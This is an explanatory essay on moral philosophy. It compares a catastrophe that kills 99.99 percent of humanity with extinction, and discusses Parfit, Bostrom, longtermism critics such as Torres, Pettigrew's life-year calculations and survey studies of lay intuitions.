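# Human Survival Weighed Against the Deaths of Almost Everyone

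## What is being compared, and who claims what?

Moral philosophers who write about human extinction often set it beside a lesser catastrophe, one that kills almost everyone but leaves enough people to start again. Hardly anybody doubts that extinction would be worse. The dispute is over how much worse, and over what the answer implies about the billions of deaths that the two catastrophes have in common. Derek Parfit gave the comparison its best-known form in 1984, with a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people. A harsher version raises the toll to 99.99 percent and yields three outcomes:

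- Outcome A: humanity avoids the catastrophe.
- Outcome B: the catastrophe kills 99.99 percent of people, and the rest may rebuild.
- Outcome C: everyone dies.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Outcome B would kill 8,199,180,000 of these people and leave 0.01 percent, or 820,000, alive. That is about the population of San Francisco. The first gap is how much worse B is than A, and the second gap is how much worse C is than B. Counted in deaths alone, the first gap is 9,999 times the second.

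The comparison depends heavily on how long a period an outcome covers. A week after the disaster, B and C would look nearly alike, but philosophers usually have a much longer period in mind. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) compares possible worlds, each roughly a complete history of everything, that share our past and differ in whether humanity goes extinct by some date. Outcome B therefore includes whatever the survivors and their descendants do over the following centuries, and outcome A includes the future of a world that never lost its 8.2 billion people.

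Mogensen also says that to picture a catastrophe avoided, we should imagine its cause gone as completely as possible while keeping the rest of history as it was. He adapts this rule from Jeff McMahan's work on the harm of death. A is therefore a world without the war or the plague, not a world in which the war breaks out a month late. The rule answers the possible objection that extinction is never much of a loss because, in the most similar alternative history, the same cause kills everyone a little later.

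The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. In this sense, humanity could outlast *Homo sapiens* if intelligent successors lived on. Outcome C leaves no such successors.

### Four claims

People who discuss these outcomes often run four claims together:

1. The ranking: A is better than B, and B is better than C.
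2. The survival-first claim: the second gap is much greater than the first.
3. The survival-only claim: only whether humanity survives matters, so the first gap counts for nothing or almost nothing.
4. The reversal claim: B can be better than A.

Some simple numbers pull them apart. Let one unit be the badness of 820,000 deaths, and set the value of A at zero.

| What counts | A | B | C | First gap | Second gap |
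|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 9,999 | 1 |
| Deaths, plus a large loss if humanity ends | 0 | −9,999 | −1,010,000 | 9,999 | 1,000,001 |
| Survival and almost nothing else | 0 | −1 | −1,000,001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Deaths, the large loss, and a better future after recovery | 0 | 10,001 | −1,010,000 | −10,001 | 1,020,001 |

Somebody who counts only deaths accepts the ranking but rejects the survival-first claim, since nearly all the damage lies between A and B. If the end of humanity counts as a further loss of a million units, the survival-first claim is true, but the survival-only claim is still false because the gap between A and B remains 9,999 units.

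If someone counts survival and almost nothing else, the survival-only claim is true, but B still ranks slightly below A, so there is no reversal. (Someone who gave the deaths no weight at all would have to rank A and B equally, and so give up half of the ranking.) A reversal requires something that makes B better than A, such as a civilisation that comes back better than the one it replaced. The bottom row subtracts the full 9,999 units for the dead and then adds 20,000 for the improved future. So a person can accept the reversal claim without being indifferent to the people who die.

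People can easily slide from survival-first to survival-only, because a large enough second gap makes the first look tiny. Bostrom's most conservative estimate is that extinction would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and 8.2 billion deaths are less than one millionth of that number. But this proportion doesn't change how many people the catastrophe in B kills or how bad it is for each of them.

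### Where the numbers come from

The figures in the table are made up. Replacing them with something better requires a view about what makes one outcome better than another, and those views share a few terms.

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life is worth living if its wellbeing over the whole life is above a zero point, and a life below that point is bad for the person who lives it. Theorists have tried several ways of defining the zero point precisely.

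The survivors in B may or may not rebuild, so B is partly a gamble. The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give the example of a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, which has a higher expected value than the certainty of saving one. By this method, the size of both gaps depends on the odds of recovery. If the survivors had no chance of rebuilding, B would lose nearly as much of the future as C does, and most of that loss would fall in the first gap instead of the second. Mogensen points out that there are other ways to value uncertain prospects, and he does not assume that expected value is the right one.

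Two general theories disagree about the size of the second gap. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing over all lives ever lived. A good life in the year 5000 adds to the sum just as a good life today does, so C is worse by the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. On the simplest reading, this excludes people whom extinction prevents from being born, so their absence does not make C any worse.

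Another pair of terms applies to extinction in particular. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens causes suffering or early death. On the further-loss view, it is also bad because of what is lost once humanity is gone, whether that is future happiness or things of value that only people can keep going, such as science and music. The two views differ on a case in which everyone freely decides to have no children and the species dies out in comfort. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this, while a further-loss theorist may find it terrible.

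Someone can accept a further loss without accepting the survival-first claim, because the loss might be modest. If it is worth 100 of the table's units, the second gap is 101 and the first is still 9,999.

### Who holds which claim

The ranking is widely accepted. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre at DePauw University, writes that everyone seems to agree on the order in Parfit's version. Survey answers mostly support this. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Among those asked without further prompting, 83 percent of a British sample, 88 percent of an American sample and 66 percent of a group of Oxford students ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst.

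Between 6.5 and 9.1 percent of the American and Chinese respondents Coleman and colleagues surveyed said that human extinction within the next hundred years would be good. Mogensen quotes the philosopher David Benatar's view that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". This view challenges the half of the ranking that places B above C, though a person can share it and still be appalled by a catastrophe that kills everyone.

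Parfit held the survival-first claim, Bostrom quotes him in support of it, and Schubert and colleagues report that many other academics who work on extinction risk agree.

It is much harder to find anyone who makes the survival-only claim in their own voice. Critics attribute it to longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. According to the philosopher Émile Torres, in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), longtermists think that even if billions of people died in a climate catastrophe, "we shouldn't be too concerned" so long as enough of civilisation survived to fulfil humanity's potential. Torres's evidence includes a sentence from Bostrom's 2009 paper *The Future of Humanity* that describes a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

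Read alone, the phrase sounds like the survival-only claim. But in the next sentence Bostrom distinguishes such a collapse from an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) and adds that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". This suggests that he gives the first gap some weight. His later paper proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle because, he says, there are other moral ends.

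The survival-only label also fits Bostrom badly because he does not think survival is enough. He counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe comparable in seriousness to extinction, even if humanity survives. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise says that analysts in the field worry at least as much about various other outcomes that would be similarly bad without involving extinction.

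Torres has a stronger case about priorities. Bostrom argues that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away" on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and a person who accepts the survival-first claim and ranks projects by expected value could spend almost everything on the second gap. Their budget would look much like a survival-only budget. Haydn Belfield, who defends longtermism, grants in *Response to Torres: The Case Against Longtermism* that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are valid, but argues that they don't apply to more recent statements of the position, above all Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

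Perhaps the closest statement to a survival-only view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the danger of superintelligent machines. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023), a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to stop such a machine from being created. Yudkowsky replied that enough people had to remain "to form a viable reproductive population", since humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He was comparing B with C. A person can prefer B to extinction almost regardless of how many people die, and still think B immeasurably worse than A.

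The reversal claim appears mostly as an awkward consequence of other views. The total view ranks outcomes only by their sum of wellbeing, so if a catastrophe somehow led to a long enough or happy enough future, it would have to rank B above A. Critics raise this as an objection more often than anyone defends it.

### Good outcomes and right acts

All four claims are about how good or bad outcomes are, not what anyone ought to do. Mogensen assumes that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, but not that it is the only thing that does. Consequentialism is the stronger view that the right act is always the one with the best results. Someone who doesn't accept it can believe that the second gap is much larger than the first and still think it wrong to kill one innocent stranger to make extinction slightly less likely.

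Torres's essay overlooks this distinction. Bostrom calculates that a tiny reduction in existential risk can have a greater expected value than billions of present lives. Torres concludes that in Bostrom's example the morally right thing would be to sacrifice billions of people for such a reduction. That conclusion does not follow from the calculation without a further premise, such as consequentialism.

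How the catastrophe comes about matters for the same reason. If an undetectable asteroid causes outcome B, nobody has done wrong. A government that caused B by launching its missiles would have committed the worst crime in history, even if the number of dead and the survivors' prospects were the same. Yet the two outcomes are equally bad if outcomes differ in value only through what happens to people. Officials who could have deflected an asteroid but chose not to belong somewhere between these two cases, and moral theories disagree about where.

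Yudkowsky's correspondent asked about another kind of case, in which someone accepts or inflicts mass death to prevent extinction. If A is impossible, the ranking is enough to show that B is the better of the two remaining outcomes, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone may kill or abandon more than eight billion people to secure it. If A is still possible, justifying the choice of B by its results also requires the reversal claim.

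## Why might extinction be far worse than the death of 99.99 percent?

The classic argument for the survival-first claim comes at the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

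Parfit's reason was that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If humanity doesn't destroy itself, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny part of civilised history. Parfit compared this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since 5,000 years is to a billion years roughly as 0.4 seconds is to a day. After a war that killed 99 percent of people, the survivors could continue that history, but a war that killed everyone would end it.

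Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would say that extinction cuts off nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. On their view, extinction is so bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. Parfit's example of a field with most of its progress still ahead was ethics without religion, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

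Parfit needed the appeal to achievement to support his argument because he had no settled theory of how to value numbers of lives. He spent several chapters looking for one and admitted in the last chapter that he had failed. The total view would have let him add up the value of lives, but it also implies that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and wanted to avoid it.

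Achievements are harder to count than lives, though, and this version of the argument assumes that the best work lies ahead. A person who thinks that nobody will ever surpass Bach has less reason to accept it. It also assumes that the survivors would rebuild science and the arts as well as the population. Eight hundred thousand people could multiply into billions without recovering physics or the symphony orchestra, and then outcome B would lose much of what this group cares about.

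### From Sidgwick to Sagan

The idea is older than nuclear weapons. Parfit credits Sidgwick with the view that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes. Sidgwick himself described a gentler crime, "a universal refusal to propagate the human species". Nobody in that case dies early, so only the loss of later happiness can make it a crime. Sidgwick (1907) also held, in *The Methods of Ethics*, that utilitarians should care about every being capable of pleasure and pain, so a full utilitarian sum would have to include how human survival affects other animals.

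The political philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a similar case in “The Futurity Problem” (1978), excerpted by the University of Notre Dame. He imagined that everyone alive freely agreed to sterilisation so that they could consume and pollute without worrying about their descendants. Nobody could call this unfair to future generations, he noted, because there wouldn't be any. But people value human life for its pleasures, for experiences and relationships such as love, or for what humans can accomplish. Future lives would almost certainly share these features, whichever of them makes life valuable, and Kavka took this as a reason to bring such lives into existence.

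Kavka added that survival would very likely carry on humanity's artistic, intellectual and scientific work. He compared the species to a person choosing between a few years of furious consumption and a long life of growing accomplishment. We tend to respect the person who chooses the long life, and he thought we should want the same for humanity. He concluded only that a moral person should not be indifferent to humanity's survival. This is much weaker than the survival-first claim, since it leaves open how survival compares with billions of deaths.

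Writing in *Foreign Affairs* about the danger that smoke from burning cities would darken and freeze the Earth, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion future lives. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years and a span of ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. By this measure, he wrote, the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills "only" hundreds of millions. He was disagreeing with people who saw only a tenfold difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone.

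Sagan's lesser war is much milder than outcome B. His figures imply a population of about five billion, and if the lesser war killed 99 percent of them, the ratio would fall from a million to about 100,000. Like Parfit, he did not rely on numbers alone, and he also listed culture and science, the planet's evolutionary history, and the significance of the lives of ancestors who contributed to their descendants' future. The New York Review of Books points out that neither Sagan nor Jonathan Schell, who raised the same issue, was a philosopher. They came to the subject through the nuclear arms race.

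### The argument in steps

Mogensen places Kavka, Parfit and Bostrom among those who explain the special importance of preventing extinction by the number of flourishing lives that people could still live. In the terms used here, their argument needs four premises:

1. If 0.01 percent of humanity survives the catastrophe, the survivors and their descendants will probably rebuild.
2. A humanity that survives or recovers will probably last for a very long time.
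3. The lives that people lead during that time will be good on the whole.
4. A good life in the far future adds as much to the value of an outcome as a good life now, even if the person might never have existed.

If all four are true, B involves only the losses between the disaster and the recovery, while C also involves the loss of everything afterwards. This makes the second gap much greater than the first.

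The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If the survivors can't rebuild, most of the loss already occurs when 99.99 percent die. If humanity has little time left in any case, extinction takes away little future. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing extinction risk, argues that a high risk in every century would have this effect. And if future lives are mostly miserable, their absence is no loss.

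The premise that future lives count like ours rests partly on the idea that the date of a life doesn't matter. In his essay, Kavka grants that we may give less weight to the wishes of the dead, but only because we can seldom do anything about them and the dead won't be there to enjoy the result. Neither reason applies to people who will live later.

He is more careful about the other idea, that adding a life makes the world better. He describes a poor couple who have some children and plan to have more. If saving for the later children would leave the existing ones seriously deprived, the couple should stop having children. If they know they will have more regardless, they should give the later children equal consideration. So a person can treat everyone who will exist as an equal and still see no reason to bring anyone into existence. To conclude that there is such a reason, Kavka needed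 his further argument about what makes life valuable. Much of the philosophical resistance to Parfit's comparison concerns this step.

### How large is the difference?

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has worked out Parfit's comparison in years of human life. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supposes that peace would lead to a stable population of 10 billion for a billion years:

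10<sup>10</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years = 10<sup>19</sup> life-years

In the war that kills 99 percent, the population falls from 8 billion to 80 million but recovers within a thousand years. Pettigrew estimates the loss at just under 8,000 billion life-years. Even if no one were alive for those thousand years, the loss relative to a population of 10 billion would be only 10<sup>13</sup> life-years. Extinction would lose nearly all of the 10<sup>19</sup> life-years, so the further loss from extinction is about a million times the loss from the war.

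If 99.99 percent died, 800,000 of Pettigrew's 8 billion people would survive instead of 80 million. If the recovery still took a thousand years, the ratio would hardly change, because the empty-Earth figure of 10<sup>13</sup> already covers any death toll. But a smaller group would probably need longer. To grow from 80 million to 10 billion in a thousand years, a population has to grow by a little under half a percent a year. At that rate, 800,000 people would need about 1,950 years, which would roughly double the loss during the recovery and halve the ratio to something like 500,000.

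The argument depends heavily on whether survivors rebuild, but only slightly on how long they take. The table below uses Pettigrew's population and time span, rounds the results, and assumes that survivors who fail to rebuild will soon die out.

| Prospects of the survivors in B | First gap (life-years) | Second gap (life-years) | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recovery in 1,000 years | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1,000,000 |
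| Certain recovery in 10,000 years | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 100,000 |
| 99 percent chance of recovery | 10<sup>17</sup> | 9.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 99 |
| 90 percent chance of recovery | 10<sup>18</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 9 |
| 50 percent chance of recovery | 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 |

Lowering the chance of recovery by one percentage point loses 10<sup>17</sup> expected life-years, 10,000 times as many as are lost during the whole thousand-year recovery. So the step from 99 to 99.99 percent dead matters mainly because of how it affects the survivors' chances of recovery. The million-to-one ratio requires recovery to be almost certain, while the survival-first claim requires only better-than-even odds. At even odds, the gap between no catastrophe and 99.99 percent dead equals the gap between 99.99 percent dead and extinction, and at lower odds the first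 gap is larger. Parfit's page doesn't address the factual question of whether 800,000 scattered people could rebuild.

Life-years are also a crude measure, since a year of misery counts the same as a year of joy. Pettigrew uses them to introduce the argument before replacing them with a measure of pleasure and pain. He then argues that a risk-averse morality could reverse the practical conclusion, because a long future might be a terrible one.

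### Astronomical waste

"Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom 2003) extends the calculation beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. Each second's delay in settling it therefore loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, Bostrom's estimate rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

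Bostrom took this as a reason to prioritize reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Arriving late would therefore waste only a tiny fraction of the time that would be lost if humanity never arrived. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is one percent of a billion and the galaxies will probably last longer than a billion years.

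Part of the harm in Outcome B is delay. By Bostrom's estimate, a delay of a thousand years is at most as bad as an added one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Pettigrew's ratio is the same, although Bostrom's population is ten trillion times larger, because population appears in both gaps and cancels out. What remains is a thousand years divided by a billion years. Someone who thinks humans will never settle other stars can therefore still accept the ratio, provided they expect humanity to last about as long on Earth.

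Bostrom concluded that "for standard utilitarians" the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. He thought many others should worry about astronomical waste too, if they believe that value adds up across people and doesn't shrink much with distance in time. But a utilitarian might care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, if nobody then alive could expect to benefit from settling space, the loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the world's six billion people. Bostrom considered this loss similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing extinction risk would be very important but not overriding.

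Critics have sometimes overlooked that condition. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres quoted the line about four priorities without its opening words about standard utilitarians. The objection is fair, because without those words a conclusion drawn from one moral theory reads like advice to everyone.

### Maxipok and the "mere ripples"

Bostrom had first proposed maxipok a year earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a rule to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Outcome A qualifies, and so does outcome B if the survivors recover fully, in which case maxipok favours neither. If the survivors might fail to recover, B lowers the probability of an okay outcome, and the rule favours A. The word "okay" is unfortunate here, since it covers a world in which more than eight billion people have just died.

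Bostrom intended maxipok as a rule of thumb for setting priorities when acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. A hospital sets priorities in the same way when it treats the most urgent cases first, which doesn't imply that a patient with a broken wrist feels no pain. Some who share Bostrom's concern for the long term reject maxipok even as a guide. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) does so partly because futures without an existential catastrophe may still differ greatly in value.

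In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that humanity is badly prepared for existential risks because people have learned to cope with recurring dangers by trial and error, and nobody can learn that way from a disaster that ends the species. His examples of recurring dangers were earthquakes, the Chernobyl accident, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He then made the remark that critics quote most. "Tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", he wrote, from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

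Torres took the phrase for the title of a short book against longtermism and objected that it reduces the Second World War, with the Holocaust and some 40 million civilian deaths, to a ripple. In his reply, Belfield found the book both insightful and polemical. Other parts of Bostrom's paper count against the harshest reading. A few paragraphs earlier, he distinguishes existential risks from "endurable" ones, which humanity could recover from, and says that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and very serious. He gives a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style regime as examples and calls both extremely horrible.

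The remark is still open to criticism. Bostrom added that these disasters had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness, which is hard to believe of the world wars unless the total includes a vast future that may never come. The image also encourages readers to view the disasters from so far away that they lose sight of the victims, whatever Bostrom himself thought about them.

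Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, has warned against this habit. Singer (2021) writes in *The Hinge of History* that looking at current problems through the lens of extinction "can shrink those problems to almost nothing" while seeming to justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He worries about how the comparison affects people's judgement, which would be a reasonable concern even if every figure in it were right.

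### Does the first gap disappear?

The first gap looks tiny only in comparison with the second. Pettigrew calculates it as nearly 8,000 billion life-years, equal to more than 100 billion lives of 70 years each, and calls it "enormous" by any reckoning. Adding a billion more years to humanity's future would double the second gap without changing the first.

The survival-only claim is appealing because of choices in which the two gaps compete. Pettigrew describes one such choice to show what the argument implies for donors. A gift to a charity that distributes mosquito nets has a 90 percent chance of saving ten children, each of whom would live 70 more years, for an expected benefit of 630 life-years. An equal gift to an imagined fund against extinction lowers the risk by one in a million billion, for an expected benefit of about 9,000 life-years. A donor who follows expected value gives to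 the fund. But the children's 630 life-years still count in full, so the same donor would choose the nets if the fund's effect on the risk were 20 times smaller.

The difference between the two claims is even clearer in choices between B and a risk of C. Suppose that recovery from B is certain and takes a thousand years. B would then mean the loss of at most 10<sup>13</sup> life-years. A one-in-a-million chance of C has the same expected loss, so someone who ranked prospects by these sums alone would regard the two as about equally bad. Many people will find it shocking that so small a risk of extinction could match more than eight billion deaths. But if the chance of C is only one in a hundred million, running that risk is better by the same sums than accepting B. Someone who cared only about human survival would still have to choose B.

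One weakness of these sums is that they give a year taken from a living person the same weight as a year that nobody ever gets to live. If each of the 8 billion victims loses 40 years, which was Bostrom's average, together they lose 320 billion life-years. That is about 4 percent of Pettigrew's figure for the first gap. The other 96 percent is years that additional people would have lived during the centuries of recovery, and most of those people are never born in B.

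## Do most people agree when they are asked?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him and to think the first gap was greater. Writers often repeated this prediction, but Schubert and colleagues tested it in 2019 and reported that nobody had done so before. They first surveyed 183 Americans, 78 percent of whom called human extinction bad. They then put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The paper gives a total of 2,507 people, slightly more than these four groups add up to.

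In the control condition, participants read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, "a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and the same catastrophe killing everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then had to say which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 percent dead and extinction. Most chose the first, as Parfit thought most people would. Only 23 percent of the British participants, 19 percent of the Americans and 37 percent of the Oxford students chose the second, which the researchers described as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

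Schubert and colleagues had changed his wording in three places. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations, and they left out the nuclear war because the cause didn't matter. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more believable.

### Four changes to the question

To find out why people answered as they did, the researchers randomly gave other participants one of four altered versions. The table shows the percentage in each group who thought the second gap was greater, leaving out anyone who had ranked the outcomes differently.

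| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44 | 35 | not asked |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The first altered version replaced the world's human population with "the world's zebra population" and kept everything else the same. The researchers picked zebras because losing them would have little effect on humans, unlike losing pigs or dogs. If people choose the first gap because they feel for the victims, they should choose it less often when they feel less sympathy. The second gap gained support in both countries. But conservation campaigns have also taught people to think of wild animals as species, so some participants may have thought about the question differently, as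 well as feeling less sympathy.

In another version, the catastrophe killed no one but caused 80 or 100 percent of people "to go sterile, meaning they cannot have children". This reduces the immediate harm while still ending humanity in the 100 percent case. The share choosing the second gap doubled in Britain, but the rise in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Involuntary sterility is also a serious harm in itself, and it still falls on four times as many people in the first gap as in the second.

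The third change added a reminder to the control version, asking participants to consider "the long-term consequences each scenario will have for humanity". It explained that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and go on to have a long future, but that extinction would leave no future at all. Although anyone who knows what extinction means already knows this, the reminder raised the share choosing the second gap from 23 to 50 percent in Britain and from 19 to 39 percent in America.

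In the utopian version, humanity lives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. This happens both if there is no catastrophe and if 80 percent die, though after the catastrophe humanity first has to recover to its original size. With this version, clear majorities in all three samples thought the second gap was greater. Schubert and colleagues attribute the increase over the reminder to the quality of the future. However, participants given the utopian version were also told that recovery was certain, rather than just possible as in the reminder, and that extinction would destroy "all of human knowledge and culture". Either addition could account for part of the increase.

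The researchers concluded that people asked without a prompt focus on the immediate deaths, partly because they feel strongly for the victims and partly because they neglect what happens later. If only immediate deaths are counted, killing 80 percent of people is most of the way to killing everyone.

The researchers also asked the control question of people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the usual ranking, 24 chose the second gap without any prompt. This suggests the question measures a belief that matters to what people do with their lives. It doesn't show that thinking about extinction leads people to that belief, since those who already held it would be most likely to take up the cause.

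### From 80 percent to 99.99

A higher death toll would probably have led even fewer people to choose the second gap. Suppose someone counts every death equally and adds a fixed further loss if humanity ends. When 80 percent die, the second gap contains the remaining 20 percent of deaths plus the further loss, so it is the greater gap if the further loss is worse than the deaths of 60 percent of humanity. When 99.99 percent die, the further loss has to be worse than the deaths of 99.98 percent. Someone who thinks the further loss is as bad as 80 percent of people dying would therefore choose the second gap in the experiment, but the first gap if the toll were 99.99 percent. Doubts about whether the survivors could recover would also push people toward the first gap.

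The forced choice also doesn't measure how much greater people think one gap is than the other. A participant who considers the second gap slightly greater gives the same answer as one who considers it a million times greater, and nobody could answer that the two were equal. The survival-first claim is that the second gap is *much* greater, so even the 77 percent in the utopian version may include many people who would reject that claim.

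About a sixth of the British control group ranked the outcomes in some other way, so the researchers didn't ask them to compare the gaps. This excluded anyone who thought a catastrophe with survivors was better than no catastrophe, so the results can't show what people who accept the reversal claim think about the gaps. The exclusions don't explain the effect of the reminder, though. Even if everyone excluded from the British control group would have chosen the second gap, and nobody excluded from the reminder group would have, the reminder group would still have chosen it more often, by 39 percent to 37.

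A more serious doubt is that the prompts may have steered people rather than informed them. In a quick assessment of the study, the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked whether the utopian version was "a bit like leading the witness". It also doubted that samples from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, represent the general public, but it granted that the result shows people are not extremely resistant to the argument. The reminder may have steered people too, because asking them to remember one consideration hints that the person asking thinks it important, and no group was asked to remember the billions of dead. Schubert and colleagues had funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which both have an interest in the subject, but they registered their main studies in advance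 and published their data.

### Extinction against other priorities

Later surveys have mostly compared preventing extinction with other public aims. In 2022, Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans, and 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The question mentioned no competing aims. In March 2024, they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight aims. Extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Opinions also varied more about extinction than about any other aim.

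The belief that extinction is unlikely only partly explains this low ranking. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, the median American said 30 percent and the median Chinese respondent said 40 percent.

The ranking also doesn't show that people care only about those who will exist anyway. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, not counting the future lives that extinction would prevent. On a person-affecting view that follows expected value, preventing those deaths could easily outrank law and order if governments could do much about the risk. Ninety-two percent of the Americans surveyed in 2022 thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they may have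 doubted that it could reduce it much.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some of a group of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of one million people, so that the larger scale of extinction would stand out. This lowered the median probability at which they said extinction should become the top priority from 20 to 9.5 percent. Yet when the same people divided resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare, they gave extinction no more weight than the other participants did. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value also left priorities unchanged, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent.

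A few sentences changed many people's judgement of which gap is greater, but a whole lesson did not change participants' priorities. These results can both be true because the questions differ. A person may come to think extinction much worse than a catastrophe with survivors and still want the next pound spent on hospitals. Coleman's team did not compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so their surveys do not replicate the 2019 experiment. Schubert and colleagues repeated that experiment themselves with the American and Oxford samples and in five supplementary studies.

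Other recent work measures attitudes only loosely related to the two gaps. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire on concern for distant generations and found that people who scored higher judged extinction more negatively, even when it was set in a remote hypothetical future. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but concern about a threat doesn't show how someone would rank it against poverty or a war with survivors. Better evidence may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, which the U.S. National Science Foundation is funding until April 2028. Its researchers call the existing literature "scanty" and plan nationally representative surveys that include trade-offs with other global problems.

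### A bias or a moral view?

Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, an article for the British Psychological Society, presents most people's answers in the 2019 experiment as a sign of cognitive biases that more careful reflection might overcome. Schubert and colleagues are more cautious, but they too suggest that people might agree with Parfit more often if they reflected more. They point out that participants who did better on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to choose the second gap.

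The reminder is the best evidence for this reading, since it changed many answers by mentioning something people already knew. But half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans still chose the first gap after reading it, and neglect of the future can't easily explain their answers. And overlooking the lost future is a moral mistake only if that future matters morally, which is the point in dispute.

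The other reading is that people hold something like a person-affecting morality, in which someone who is never born is not a victim. The Unjournal partly supports this reading, taking the unprompted answers as evidence that people's first intuitions don't follow the total view. But the utopian version is hard to explain this way. The people who would enjoy utopia after a catastrophe and a long recovery are mostly unborn, so on a simple person-affecting view their happiness should add nothing to the second gap. Yet the promise of utopia led most participants to judge the second gap larger.

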